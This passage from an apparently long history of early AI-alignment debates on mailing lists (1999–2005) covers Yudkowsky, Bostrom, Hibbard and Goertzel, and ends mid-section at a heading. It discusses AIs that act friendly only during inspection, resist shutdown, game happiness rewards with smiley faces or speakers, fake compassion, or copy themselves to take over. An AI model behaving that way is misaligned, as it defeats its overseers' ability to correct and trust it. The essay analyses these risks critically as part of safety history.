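Samantha Atkins, another list member, doubted that programmers could make any goal last. She held that robots which evolved to human level and beyond would define themselves, and pointed out that nobody can program even humans to be friendly all the time. People could make friendliness more likely, she wrote, but there were "utterly no guarantees". Her doubt is more serious than Zero Powers's because a machine could lose its original goal without choosing to. Her comparison with humans is less helpful, since parents and teachers work with motives that evolution has already supplied.

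Yudkowsky had not entirely given up the idea that a machine might discover its goals. When Zero Powers asked how to keep an AI to its purpose once it began asking existential questions, Yudkowsky answered that it depended on whether an objective morality existed. If none existed, the questions had no answers, and the AI would have no reason to drop its goals just because they lacked an ultimate justification. Its programmers would have told it so from the start. If one did exist, the programmers' suggestions would "get junked anyway". Zero Powers replied that this conceded there was little assurance of a human-friendly AI. He was right about the second case, in which people would depend on what the objective morality turned out to require, as they had in Yudkowsky's 1998 writings. But Yudkowsky now planned for both cases. On 8 September, xgl remarked that this was the first confirmation he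 had seen that the design allowed for there being no objective ethics.

Barbara Lamar found an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's descriptions of AI. He had said that an AI would do what people asked for lack of anything better to do, but also that it would help to prevent mistakes that might interfere with "its own goals". She asked how an AI with no preferences could have goals of its own. An idle person may do as he is asked because he would rather be busy, but a machine with no preferences would not prefer obeying a request to ignoring it. A machine that does what people ask must already have that as a goal. Yudkowsky had not explained where this goal would come from, but the next day he told Reeves that the programmers would put it there.

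### Leitl and evolution among AIs

Eugene Leitl, who posted from a university address in Munich, thought natural selection would eventually defeat the programmers' intentions. Leitl (2000) understood Yudkowsky's plan as an attempt to control the conditions under which one AI improved itself. That AI would improve so quickly that it could occupy the niche and keep everyone else out, "effectively becoming a pet god". But Leitl warned that if the AI kept rewriting pieces of itself, Darwin would try to come in "through every back door".

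In Leitl's scenario, the first AI to get loose on the network would spread mutated copies of itself. Copying a program is much faster than adding computers, so the copies would immediately run short of room and begin to compete. Those best at getting and holding computers would survive, and friendliness to humans would not help them. Leitl said he assumed only physical limits to computing and "imperfect reproduction in face of limited resources".

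J. R. Molloy, his main opponent, wanted to use evolution to make AIs friendly. Developers would copy an AI millions of times, let the friendliest copies reproduce and terminate the rest. He expected docility to be in the AIs' genetic code by the time they overtook humans. Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and guarantee their behaviour in all possible situations. He also argued that only the first AI to enter a loop of self-improvement would matter, because it would wipe out the others and only then diversify. Molloy's method would also have selected for behaviour that inspectors could see, so an AI that only acted friendly during inspections would have had as many descendants as one that was friendly.

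Molloy also believed that intelligent machines would be friendly "because it's the intelligent way to go". Leitl answered that humans are intelligent and yet inflict more agony than any other animal, because intelligence lets them pursue their aims on a larger scale. He thought cats or weasels would have done worse in their place. He conceded that repeated dealings can lead selfish agents to cooperate, but argued that a superintelligence would have as little to gain from humans as humans have from an ant colony three streets away. He didn't expect it to be grateful to its creators either, and asked Atkins whether she was sentimentally attached to cyanobacteria, which are progenitors of humans.

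Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make it sensible for an AI to split into competing species. He thought friendliness, survival and happiness would not, and that it was plausible only if the AI had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare. Leitl replied that this was an emergent property, and that anything that copies itself imperfectly when resources are limited is already subject to Darwinian selection.

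Leitl was right that selection doesn't need a motive. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without wanting to. But selection does need copies that differ, and an AI that doesn't want rivals can take care not to make any. Computers can compare a copy with the original bit by bit. Suppose the chance of missing a change in a copy's goals is one in 10²⁰, and the AI makes a trillion copies. The expected number of altered copies is

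10¹² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻⁸,

or one chance in a hundred million that there is even one. No living thing copies itself so accurately.

His remark about rewriting is harder to answer, because an improved version has to differ from the old one, so comparing them bit by bit won't reveal whether the goals have survived. If one redesign in a thousand goes slightly wrong, and a thousand branches of an AI each redesign themselves once, on average one will go wrong. Leitl also thought that an AI beyond a certain size would have to set up distant clones of itself, which would amount to a population. But his own account includes a period when a single AI has defeated all its competitors and its goals decide what happens. He doesn't explain why such a capable AI would let its altered copies take over.

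Leitl therefore wanted programs that evolve by mutating machine code to be regulated, and the research confined to buildings permanently cut off from the network. Data could go in but never out, and staff would destroy old hard drives with thermite. He wrote that if somebody was about to build a superhuman AI in defiance of a universal moratorium, he would "nuke him without a second thought". Atkins replied that if, as Leitl claimed, an AI could get nothing from people except their atoms, everyone should work to make sure that nobody ever built one, though she hoped for better scenarios.

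He also complained that "friendly" means different things to different observers, and said Yudkowsky should call his version "Eliezer-Friendly". Lamar said she had raised the same point with Yudkowsky early in the thread and had received no response. Atkins answered this message of hers.

### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

On 6 November 2000 Yudkowsky told the list that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken objective morality as the default assumption. He wrote that he had since got over this and could now phrase everything in terms of cause and effect. He probably changed his default assumption between November 1999, when he still defended his moral logic, and 5 September 2000, when he was already calling arbitrary supergoals the default.

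By his later recollection, the decisive moment came at least two years after that. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, recalled that in 2002 he was still contrasting natural selection, which is blind, with human intelligence, which looks ahead. Then, for a science-fiction story he never finished, he invented a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without thinking or evolving. This third example let him form the general idea of an "optimization process", anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He saw that one could give such a process any target.

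He also saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. A machine looking for its purpose has a reason to collect whatever would be useful for any purpose, and if there is no purpose to find, it keeps collecting. He was embarrassed to have missed this for six years, which would put the discovery in about 2003.

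In 2008 Yudkowsky described his 2001 self as fighting a rearguard action and never saying outright that he had been wrong, but his message of November 2000 comes close to saying it. He warned readers in 2008 that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the year. A commenter remembered the change as happening about a year earlier, and recalled being relieved when Yudkowsky's long paper on Friendly AI came out in late 2000 or early 2001. The draft appeared in April 2001, so the commenter's dates are also slightly wrong.

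Yudkowsky may have changed his mind twice, which would explain most of the discrepancy. In 2000 he stopped assuming that a superintelligence would get its goals from an objective morality. He became certain only later that it could pursue a worthless goal with complete competence. He recalled that in 2001 he recommended Friendly AI as a precaution and didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips. His messages from the thread support this, since he described using humans as spare parts only as a possibility under discussion.

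Yudkowsky's explanation of his original error changed less than the dates he gave. In December 2004 he traced his belief in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" to the same childhood arguments that he described again in 2008. He still thought that intelligence and morality were connected in humans, but that he had been wrong to assume the same of machines.

### Creating Friendly AI

In September 2000 Yudkowsky began what he expected to be a small paper on these questions. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he announced a draft that was more than twice as long as the rest of the document it belonged to. The official version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed on 15 June and runs to nearly 300 pages. In it he ruled out any method that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such a method would fail as the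 AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

His design begins with the difference between supergoals and subgoals. The supergoals determine how desirable each outcome is. An action has no desirability of its own, and gets it from the outcomes it may lead to, each weighted by its probability:

D(action) = Σ P(outcome given the action) × D(outcome).

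Suppose an AI's only supergoal is to save lives. Ordering a vaccine has a 90% chance of saving 100 people and otherwise does nothing, so its desirability is 0.9 × 100 = 90. Taking over the city's power supply to run a bigger search for drugs has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of killing 200, so its desirability is 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 200 = 50. The AI therefore orders the vaccine. If it learns that the vaccine doesn't work, the desirability of ordering it immediately drops to zero. People, however, can come to value a means for its own sake. A man who began saving money for his children may go on hoarding it after they have grown rich, because he has come to like having it.

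Yudkowsky used an imaginary planet to show why such a system doesn't need instructions for every case. The planet's two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI with the same goal can find out which side is safer and direct traffic to that side, so its programmers don't have to settle the question.

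In October 2000, Yudkowsky reported an objection from Marvin Minsky, who had attended his talk on Friendly AI. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, Minsky feared that an AI working on the Goldbach Conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) might kill everyone so that nobody could get in its way. Yudkowsky thought that this confused a subgoal with a supergoal, and dismissed Minsky "unless something new pops up". He was right about an AI that seeks a proof only as a way to help people, since killing them would defeat the purpose. But if the proof is the AI's supergoal, killing everyone who might switch it off would serve that goal. Minsky may have had such a machine in mind, and Yudkowsky could dismiss the example only by assuming that the programmers had already made the AI friendly.

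He discussed a similar case in the book, in which an AI turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, another unproved claim that bears on prime numbers. He observed that the story upsets people because they can all tell that this is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI could fully understand whatever lets humans make such judgements, its design might not need compromises. But as Bostrom had warned him in 1998, a machine could understand the judgement perfectly and still pursue only the proof, so the AI would also need a supergoal that gave weight to the judgement.

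Yudkowsky called it absurd to think that AIs would rebel as oppressed humans do. In the thread he had told Lorrey that a slavemaster controls somebody who already has "an entire mind full of desires" that conflict with the master's. Those desires evolved because ancestors who resisted domination tended to leave more descendants. Selfishness has the same origin. A machine might work out that retaliation deters attackers, but it would retaliate only when this served its supergoals, without feeling any urge to do so.

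On this view, a machine would not rebel out of resentment, but one with the wrong supergoal could still resist being switched off. Yudkowsky's draft has a section on "convergent subgoals", which are subgoals that are useful for many different supergoals. Staying switched on is an obvious example.

His remedy for a wrong supergoal was to make the AI uncertain about its own goals. It should treat what its programmers tell it as evidence of what its supergoals ought to be, rather than as a definition. Suppose the programmers' first instructions were clumsy, and the AI thinks it 80% likely that they want people to report being happy and 20% likely that they want people to live well. It proposes to drug everyone, and the programmers object. They would object with a probability of 5% if they wanted happy reports, and 90% if they wanted people to live well. By Bayes's rule, the probability that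 they want people to live well rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%.

The AI drops the plan. If it had taken the first instructions as a definition, the objection would have been merely an obstacle.

This also explains why Yudkowsky insisted in the thread that nobody could build a friendly AI without being its friend. Zero Powers took him to mean that the AI would return the friendship, and asked how anyone could teach a machine reciprocity without also giving it the idea of cheating. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would not reciprocate. A programmer who was friendly towards it would tell it the truth and want it to understand, which the design needed because a programmer's statements are good evidence only if the programmer is honest.

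The method can fail in several ways. If the AI gives the right goal a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability. If it becomes certain too early, it will ignore later evidence. The programmers also still have to make it care about what they mean, a difficulty that Bostrom's 1998 proposal also faced. They have to get this part right in advance, because the AI won't accept corrections until this part works. Yudkowsky knew that there might be no second chance. He had told Lorrey that one doesn't do research in this area but "gets it right the first time."

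Yudkowsky was still optimistic about what success would bring. He summed up friendliness for human readers as partly "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he warned them not to accept trade-offs too early. He also kept part of the moral-insight argument. A perfect Friendly AI, he wrote, would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was, and would redesign itself if somebody found a better philosophy than his. This was his best answer to the charge that he was building an "Eliezer-Friendly" machine. In 1996 he had expected any superintelligence to become wiser than its makers about right and wrong, but now he thought its makers would have to build that ability into it. He admitted that he was describing an ideal and that he had set aside whether an AI so open to philosophy would have a more fragile morality.

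### Bostrom's paperclips

Bostrom set out the new view much more briefly in his six-page paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He allowed that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, but he held that its original motives would be up to its designers and need not resemble human ones. Humans are rarely willing slaves, yet a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and feel no desire to free itself. It could equally well want only to make as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal.

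Paperclips make a good example because nobody would think they are worth more than human life. If the machine's goal were knowledge or beauty, a reader might suspect that it had found something that was. The machine might understand better than any human why people find its goal ridiculous, but this would not lead it to make fewer paperclips.

Bostrom gave two reasons why the initial goals matter. The first superintelligence might have no rivals, in which case it could bring about almost any outcome and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. It would also have a reason to keep its goals, as Bostrom had argued to Billy Brown in 1999. He now compared it to a true friend, who wants to go on caring about you, and limited the argument to a mind with a clearly defined top goal, which humans may not have. He recommended giving superintelligences such a goal. The advice is sound if the programmers choose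 the right one, but a superintelligence designed to make paperclips would have the same reason to keep its goal.

A machine's goals can come from its design without being the goals its designers intended, just as every bug in a program comes from what somebody wrote, though nobody wanted it. Yudkowsky's remark about the programming team can suggest both that the goals come from the design and that the designers will get the goals they intend. In the thread, a member named Wilson recalled a novel in which people order robots to make humans happy. The robots notice how much people complain, conclude that life itself irritates them, and decide to kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that this was why a superintelligence needed "a grain of common sense". But somebody would have to design the common sense too, and could make a mistake in doing so.

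Bostrom considered several ways designers could go wrong. A well-meaning team might make "a big mistake" in the goal system and end up with the paperclip machine, though he didn't describe a mistake that would lead to paperclips. The team might also get exactly what they asked for and find it a false utopia, in which people had irreversibly lost something essential to a good life. Other designers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. Better engineering would not prevent this, and might make it more likely. Bostrom thought that at least all humans, and probably many other creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits.

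He suggested asking the superintelligence itself to help word its goal. It could estimate how we would judge an outcome if we were more intelligent, had better memories, and had thought about it for a very long time. But the designers would still have to build a machine with the goal of giving them an honest estimate. Yudkowsky soon proposed a similar idea called Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

Even so, Bostrom did not want to wait. Somebody would probably build superintelligence sooner or later, he argued, and it could then help to protect people from other dangers, above all from nanotechnology used in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. He concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He gave no figures, but invented ones show how the two halves of this advice pull against each other. Suppose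 that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and a carefully built superintelligence has a 30% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is

0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the chance is 70%. On these numbers, hurrying is worthwhile only if it doesn't raise the risk from superintelligence above 44%.

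## 2001–2005: Rival plans for a good superintelligence on the SL4 list

If a superintelligence would have whatever goals its makers gave it, somebody had to choose those goals and find a way to install them. Yudkowsky worked on this problem at the Singularity Institute and substantially revised his plan in 2004. Two other AI researchers on SL4, Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel, had their own plans and thought that parts of his would fail.

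### Human happiness as the reward

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, built his plan on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives numerical rewards for the results, and gradually does more of whatever earns them. He thought human brains worked this way. He counted evolution and science as further examples, because survival rewards useful mutations and successful predictions reward good theories. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) explained that he had wanted an alternative to Asimov's Laws, whose ambiguities he thought nobody could resolve. Programmers would give a machine motives that led to safe behaviour instead of constraining it with rules, and its reward would be human happiness.

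In the plan Hibbard published in 2001, people would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that ability would then stay fixed. By 2004 he wanted the machine to keep learning. It would earn one reward for agreeing with people about what happiness was, and another for making people happy in that sense. Moravec had described robots with a similar module, which sent a "trouble" signal when somebody was in distress, but Hibbard was planning for machines more intelligent than any human.

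Hibbard tried to close the obvious loopholes. A machine that scored each person's happiness from −10 to 10 and maximised the average could do so by killing unhappy people. If nine people score 5 and a tenth scores −8, the average is 3.7, but it rises to 5 if the machine kills the tenth person and counts only the survivors. Hibbard's machine would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so the killing would lower the average to 3.5. He also gave unhappiness more weight than happiness, and wanted the machine to work out what would make each person happy in the long term. Such rules work against the loopholes their author has thought of, but a machine that drugged everyone into lasting contentment might still satisfy all of them.

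Hibbard (2003) attacked the Singularity Institute's recommendations in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, dated May 2003. The guidelines described how an AI should learn its supergoal, but he found no rigorous standard in them for key words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". He expected rich corporations and governments to own the most powerful machines and define these words to suit themselves, which was one reason he wanted regulation. He also found a gap in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's long 2001 paper. To work out what friendliness meant, he argued, an AI would have to know most humans well enough to separate the layers of their minds. Only a superintelligence could do this, so Hibbard asked which values would guide the AI's learning until it became one. When somebody defended the guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values, he answered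 that "values can only be derived from values".

Hibbard was right about this, because a mind with no values has no reason to prefer one candidate value to another. Barbara Lamar had raised a similar objection in 2000. But his principle also applies to his own plan, since a reward passes on the values of whoever chose it, and Hibbard had chosen happiness.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded the next day that his theory still lacked an account of how one moral system builds another, in terms of physical things, sensory information and computations. He wrote that a young AI should stay out of the real world until it matured, and that if it had to act before then, it might as well do what its programmer said. He wanted to give an AI the human capacity for moral growth, "not a morality frozen in time". He considered the early twentieth century barbaric by the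 standards of 2003, and was almost certain that later people would think the same of 2003.

Yudkowsky worried much less than Hibbard about selfish builders. He argued that anyone who tried to build an AI to serve a company's profits would lack the understanding to make it do even that, and would destroy the world by accident. He doubted that anyone able to master the art would use it for something "so small and mean". He was expecting a particular kind of understanding to make programmers good, though he had stopped expecting intelligence to do the same for machines. Bostrom's objection about machines applies to programmers too, since a person might understand human morality well enough to build it into an AI and still prefer to build in something else.

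### Smiles without people

Yudkowsky also objected to any plan that trained a machine on signs of happiness. He argued that an AI rewarded for making humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In 2006 he was preparing to use Hibbard's 2001 paper as an example of this failure in a book chapter. Hibbard protested that the example failed for trivial reasons, and Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that the problem applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general.

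Hibbard thought the story was inconsistent, because it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky answered, in a passage that Hibbard quoted, that distinguishing them was easy for any AI. What mattered was which of them the machine would group with the smiles that its trainers had marked as good. He imagined training data with three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". The AI grows up and meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three molecular smiley faces and some galaxies. "Human smiles" fits the training data perfectly, but so does "anything shaped like a smile". The data alone are in fact compatible with every possible way of sorting the new things, of which there are

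2¹⁸ = 262,144.

Any sensible learner would ignore most of these as absurd, but it could easily choose smile shapes. More intelligence would not correct the choice, because nothing in the new pictures shows which sorting the trainers wanted.

Hibbard replied that people agree about such things well enough to understand one another, since everyone can see that a smiley face is not a person, and that a superintelligence would learn to sort as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He no longer defended the fixed recognition of his 2001 paper, and said he would intervene if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from it. Yudkowsky had already applied the same objection to the 2004 version, arguing that the machine might fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which would produce the signs of agreement without any people to agree.

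If a superintelligence's reward counts sounds of approval, it can build speakers to make those sounds even though it knows that a speaker isn't a person. It would surely know what people meant by happiness, as Hibbard said, but its reward would still count the sounds. Hibbard's best protection was that people would keep correcting the machine while it learned. That might work while pleasing people was easier for the machine than manufacturing or bypassing their approval, which might not be true of a superintelligence for long. Hibbard did not expect a machine to discover its own morality, but he still relied on its intelligence to interpret correctly what people had told it to value.

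### Goertzel's Webminds

Goertzel began with more confidence. On 1 October 2000 he told SL4 that he worried more about evil humans using AI than about AI becoming evil through its own motives. In *Pointless Re*, Brian Atkins (2000), a director of the Singularity Institute, forwarded the message to Leitl with an excerpt from Goertzel's forthcoming book. Goertzel was then developing an AI system called Webmind. He argued that such systems would grow up serving people on the internet, not hunting or competing to lead a pack, so they would have no built-in urge for aggression.

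In Goertzel's plan, programmers would make a Webmind compassionate by making its happiness increase when it sensed that those it dealt with were happy. He saw that with no other motive, Webminds would become "a community of morons, babbling digital nonsense to each other", so he also rewarded them for finding patterns and satisfying users. He reported simulations in which compassion made the whole community more intelligent. But a single selfish Webmind could exploit its compassionate neighbours and "make itself king", and other owners would soon want selfish ones too. A global authority couldn't keep them off the internet. The only remedy he saw was for compassionate Webminds to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when they would gain by dealing with them, but the selfish ones would then learn to fake compassion.

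This led him to doubt that intelligence makes a society good. He wrote that more intelligent members are better both at recognising goodness and at deceiving one another, and that the two effects probably cancel out. He placed his hopes in adaptability, because humans are stuck with instincts that suited small tribes, while a Webmind with such instincts could rewire itself to be less violent. But it would do so only if it already preferred to be less violent, and a selfish Webmind could just as easily rewire itself to be a better liar.

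### Joyous growth

By 2004 Goertzel was asking which values would survive such rewiring. In *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, Goertzel (2004) distinguished specific rules, such as not killing people, from the ethical systems that generate them, and both from abstract principles about what is desirable in the universe. Another member had proposed an abundance of pleasant experience as the highest principle. Goertzel thought this alone might lead to a universe of one endless, mindless orgasm, so he added growth and called the result the Principle of Joyous Growth. He regarded Friendly AI as one reasonable ethical system among many compatible with the principle.

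Two weeks later, Goertzel (2004) developed the idea at length in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He used "transcension" to mean a fundamental change, fast or slow, in the nature of life and mind. He defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, and added choice as a third value to get Voluntary Joyous Growth.

Programmers would teach the principle to a "baby AI" by setting an example and scolding it when it behaved badly, and would regularly inspect and adjust its brain. Goertzel thought nobody could teach a young mind through abstractions alone, so the programmers would start it off with a specific ethical system. They would also build the principle into the machine's thinking. Novamente, his next AI design, could reward its concept-forming processes for producing concepts that contained new patterns and were pleasant to think about.

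He expected the rule "Don't kill humans" to disappear eventually as the machine repeatedly rewrote itself, because the rule was too specific. He thought human moral intuition as a whole was too messy to last. An abstract principle had a better chance, he thought, especially if it was an attractor, meaning a pattern that many different systems tend to fall into from many starting points. Growth seemed to him to be an attractor because new patterns generate more new patterns. He called this an intuition and wanted to test it on simple self-modifying AIs before anyone built a powerful one.

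Goertzel was sensible to want experiments, but his intuition is doubtful. A paperclip machine has a specific goal and every reason to carry it over into each new version of itself. If carelessness erodes goals, an abstract principle may survive in name while its meaning changes. "Growth" could come to mean the growth of almost anything, and Goertzel expected the principle to become attached to things other than human feelings. A goal that lasts also isn't necessarily good. He wrote that a "lust for power" would probably persist too, because it was simple and abstract, although he thought somebody would have to program it in first.

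Yudkowsky had argued in 1998 that arbitrary goals would wear away and true ones would return. Goertzel made a similar argument about attractors instead of truths, though he denied that attractors were logically correct. He therefore kept a weaker version of the old hope that the nature of the universe would eventually lead to the right values.

### What joyous growth offers existing humans

Without choice, Goertzel's principle of Joyous Growth offers people very little. He said it was "definitively un-Friendly" in Yudkowsky's sense, because humans are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". He added choice partly to prevent better minds from painlessly replacing inferior ones.

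But choice was only one of three values to weigh, and where two beings' choices conflicted he would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall. Goertzel gave no weights, but suppose that a unit of choice counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, and that the machine would override six billion people by taking the Earth. The loss is

10 × 6 billion = 60 billion.

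If the planet's matter could run a trillion new minds, each adding one unit of happiness, the gain would be a trillion units and the machine should take it. To save the Earth, choice would have to count about 167 times as much as happiness, and even more once the machine learned to fit in more minds.

Goertzel openly doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living as they did. He listed three remaining options: lying to people about this, persuading them that the risk was worth taking, or going ahead against their will. He favoured persuasion. He also described the "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and ends itself gracefully, but immediately added that he was being intentionally outrageous and did not want humanity to do it. Still, he wrote that a legacy of voluntary joyous growth would matter much more than whether the human race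 continued for millions of years. Moravec had offered the same consolation using a family metaphor, and Goertzel's "growth" is also close to what More had called extropy.

Goertzel's fallback, if experiments showed that self-improving machines were too dangerous, was an "AI Big Brother." It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, and its goal would be to keep itself and them much as they were. It might have to scan everyone's brain for dangerous research ideas and, in extreme cases, alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. Goertzel disliked this plan, but it would have protected existing humans better than the one he preferred.

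### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced much of his earlier account of what a Friendly AI should do. *Update to Friendly AI theory* (Yudkowsky, 2004) announced an essay then called "Collective Volition" and said that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole human species was happy with the plan. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced the main idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

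The AI would extend this to harder cases by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. It concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

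The AI would repeat this extrapolation for all of humanity and act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky wanted wishes weighed by strength and consistency rather than put to a majority vote, so a clear preference held by 10% of people might defeat a muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, but if one multiplies each group's share by the strength of its preference, and the minority feels ten times as strongly, then 0.1 × 10 = 1 beats 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if the AI predicted that after growing up almost unimaginably far we would probably prize cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp today, it should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself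 down.

All this was only a starting procedure, which the extrapolated humans could replace or abolish. Within two days of writing the rules about agreement, Yudkowsky decided that even these might belong to a later stage, but he left them in to show that he was still working things out.

Yudkowsky preferred this to a fixed list of values for several reasons. People have hundreds of drives, so an AI given perfect copies of only ten would trample on the rest. In Jack Williamson's story With Folded Hands, for example, robots protect people from every harm but take away their liberty. A list would also make its writers' mistakes permanent, and one written early enough would have preserved slavery. It would also give everyone a motive to fight over who wrote it. Yudkowsky asked himself what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared getting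 it wrong. He would not want them to install their present beliefs, so he concluded that he should not install his own. They might advise him to include all of humanity and to extrapolate a medium distance, past people's muddled first objections, in the hope that everyone would come to accept Islam.

This is an attractive argument for fairness, but the two sides agree on a procedure partly because each expects to like the result, and at least one of them is wrong. People often accept a court for the same reason, but the losers of a lawsuit can appeal or campaign to change the law, whereas the losers here might have no such recourse once a superintelligence had settled the question.

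### Objections to extrapolation

Yudkowsky thought arguing about the outcome was a distraction from the technical work, so he announced a price for doing it on SL4. A $10 donation to the Singularity Institute bought the right to argue for 48 hours, and $1,000 bought the right to argue until the Singularity. People still questioned how the procedure would work. Michael Roy Ames thought the collective volition was information an AI would use to find out what humans wanted. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Collective Volition*, replied that the AI should treat its own decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humanity would decide, because an AI that merely tried to satisfy people's wishes might alter people to make their wishes easy to satisfy.

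This is a better answer to counterfeiting than Hibbard had, because smiles and approving noises don't count as evidence of success. But the programmers would have to define the extrapolation correctly. Yudkowsky joked that somebody could give the same name to a procedure that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves. A subtler mistake would be much harder to notice. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also thought something about even a good future was guaranteed to horrify people of the present, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge therefore couldn't take his own horror as proof that the procedure had failed.

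In his December 2005 *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the new theory an improvement but thought it would probably never produce a single answer. The AI could predict only a range of possible futures, and people might want different things in each. If it then shut down, nothing would stop somebody else from building a worse machine. He repeated his question about which values would guide the AI while it was learning. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky expected other people's machines to confuse humans with smiley faces but his own to recognise a human scream. This last complaint is partly fair, because Yudkowsky's AI would need the right concept of a human before it could extrapolate anyone's volition, and he had not explained how programmers would give it one.

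Goertzel had raised a different difficulty in February 2004, before the essay appeared, when Yudkowsky still described his goal as "humaneness", or what humans wish they were. Goertzel pointed out that most people believe in God and consider this a good part of themselves, so an AI built on their wishes might believe too, which he thought ethically undesirable. The AI could instead be built on what wiser humans would wish, but somebody would have to define "wiser". Yudkowsky's essay takes the definition from people's own wishes about how to change. This avoids imposing a programmer's idea of wisdom, but someone who wishes above all to keep his faith may never become wiser by Goertzel's standard. Goertzel later proposed repeated extrapolations in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, signed Ben G, and asked how anyone could know that a machine would still want to build the extrapolator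 once it was more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky did not promise that humans would survive as they were. That would depend on what they turned out to want, though he hoped to give their wish to live its due weight. He expected extrapolation to bring out "the light in human nature", but admitted that he was not sure about this. In 1996 he had trusted any superintelligence to find out what was right, but he no longer believed that understanding would improve an arbitrary machine. He still hoped that it would improve people, and he now trusted them to find out what was right if a machine could work out where more knowledge and thought would lead them.

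### Marc Geddes and objective morality

Marc Geddes still held the older belief in August 2005. In *Geddes's final hurrah*, Geddes (2005) announced that he was leaving SL4 "guns blazing" and set out four proofs of objective morality. He first attacked the idea that volition is the foundation of mind. He argued that the laws connecting thoughts to brains must be the same for all conscious beings, so morality has an objective basis in them. But minds could obey the same laws of thought and still want different things, just as computers can obey the same laws of physics and run different programs.

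Geddes also appealed to the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen's Free Will Theorem, under which elementary particles have some free will if experimenters do. He concluded that even inanimate particles could count as moral agents. If so, ordinary objects consist of moral agents, and it is hard to see what this implies about how a machine would treat people.

Geddes's best argument started from the premise that a mind cannot try every possible solution to a hard problem, so it needs rules of thumb to decide which ideas to pursue. Mathematicians, for example, look for elegant proofs. He regarded such preferences as value judgements. Harder problems require more of them, he argued, so above a certain level of intelligence they dominate, and intelligence becomes indistinguishable from morality.

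The first half of this argument is reasonable. A chess program can't examine every line of play, so it may count a queen as worth nine pawns and favour moves that protect it. A better program makes better judgements, but they are still judgements about how to win at chess. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would need excellent judgement about steel, energy and human opposition, but that judgement would give it no reason to spare anyone.

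Yudkowsky's essay had already allowed for the possibility that Geddes was right about morality. If some moral argument was so compelling that every open-minded human had to accept it, the extrapolation would find it and the AI would act on it. Yudkowsky thought such an argument unlikely to exist, but its existence would not undermine his plan. Geddes's four proofs do not establish the stronger conclusion he needed, that any sufficiently intelligent machine would accept the argument and obey it whatever its programmers had done.

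## 1999–2005: Ray Kurzweil's answer that humans and machines would merge

Yudkowsky, Hibbard and Goertzel all asked how a superintelligence would treat people. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his reading machines, music synthesizers and work on speech recognition, thought this question would largely disappear because people would join their brains to the machines. Extropians already knew the idea. More's *Principles* had ended in a "posthuman synthesis", and Vinge had suggested intelligence amplification as an alternative to building separate minds. Kurzweil added dates and figures and brought the idea to a much larger audience. He also knew people in the circle, and thanked More and Moravec for checking the science in his 2005 book.

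### The timetable

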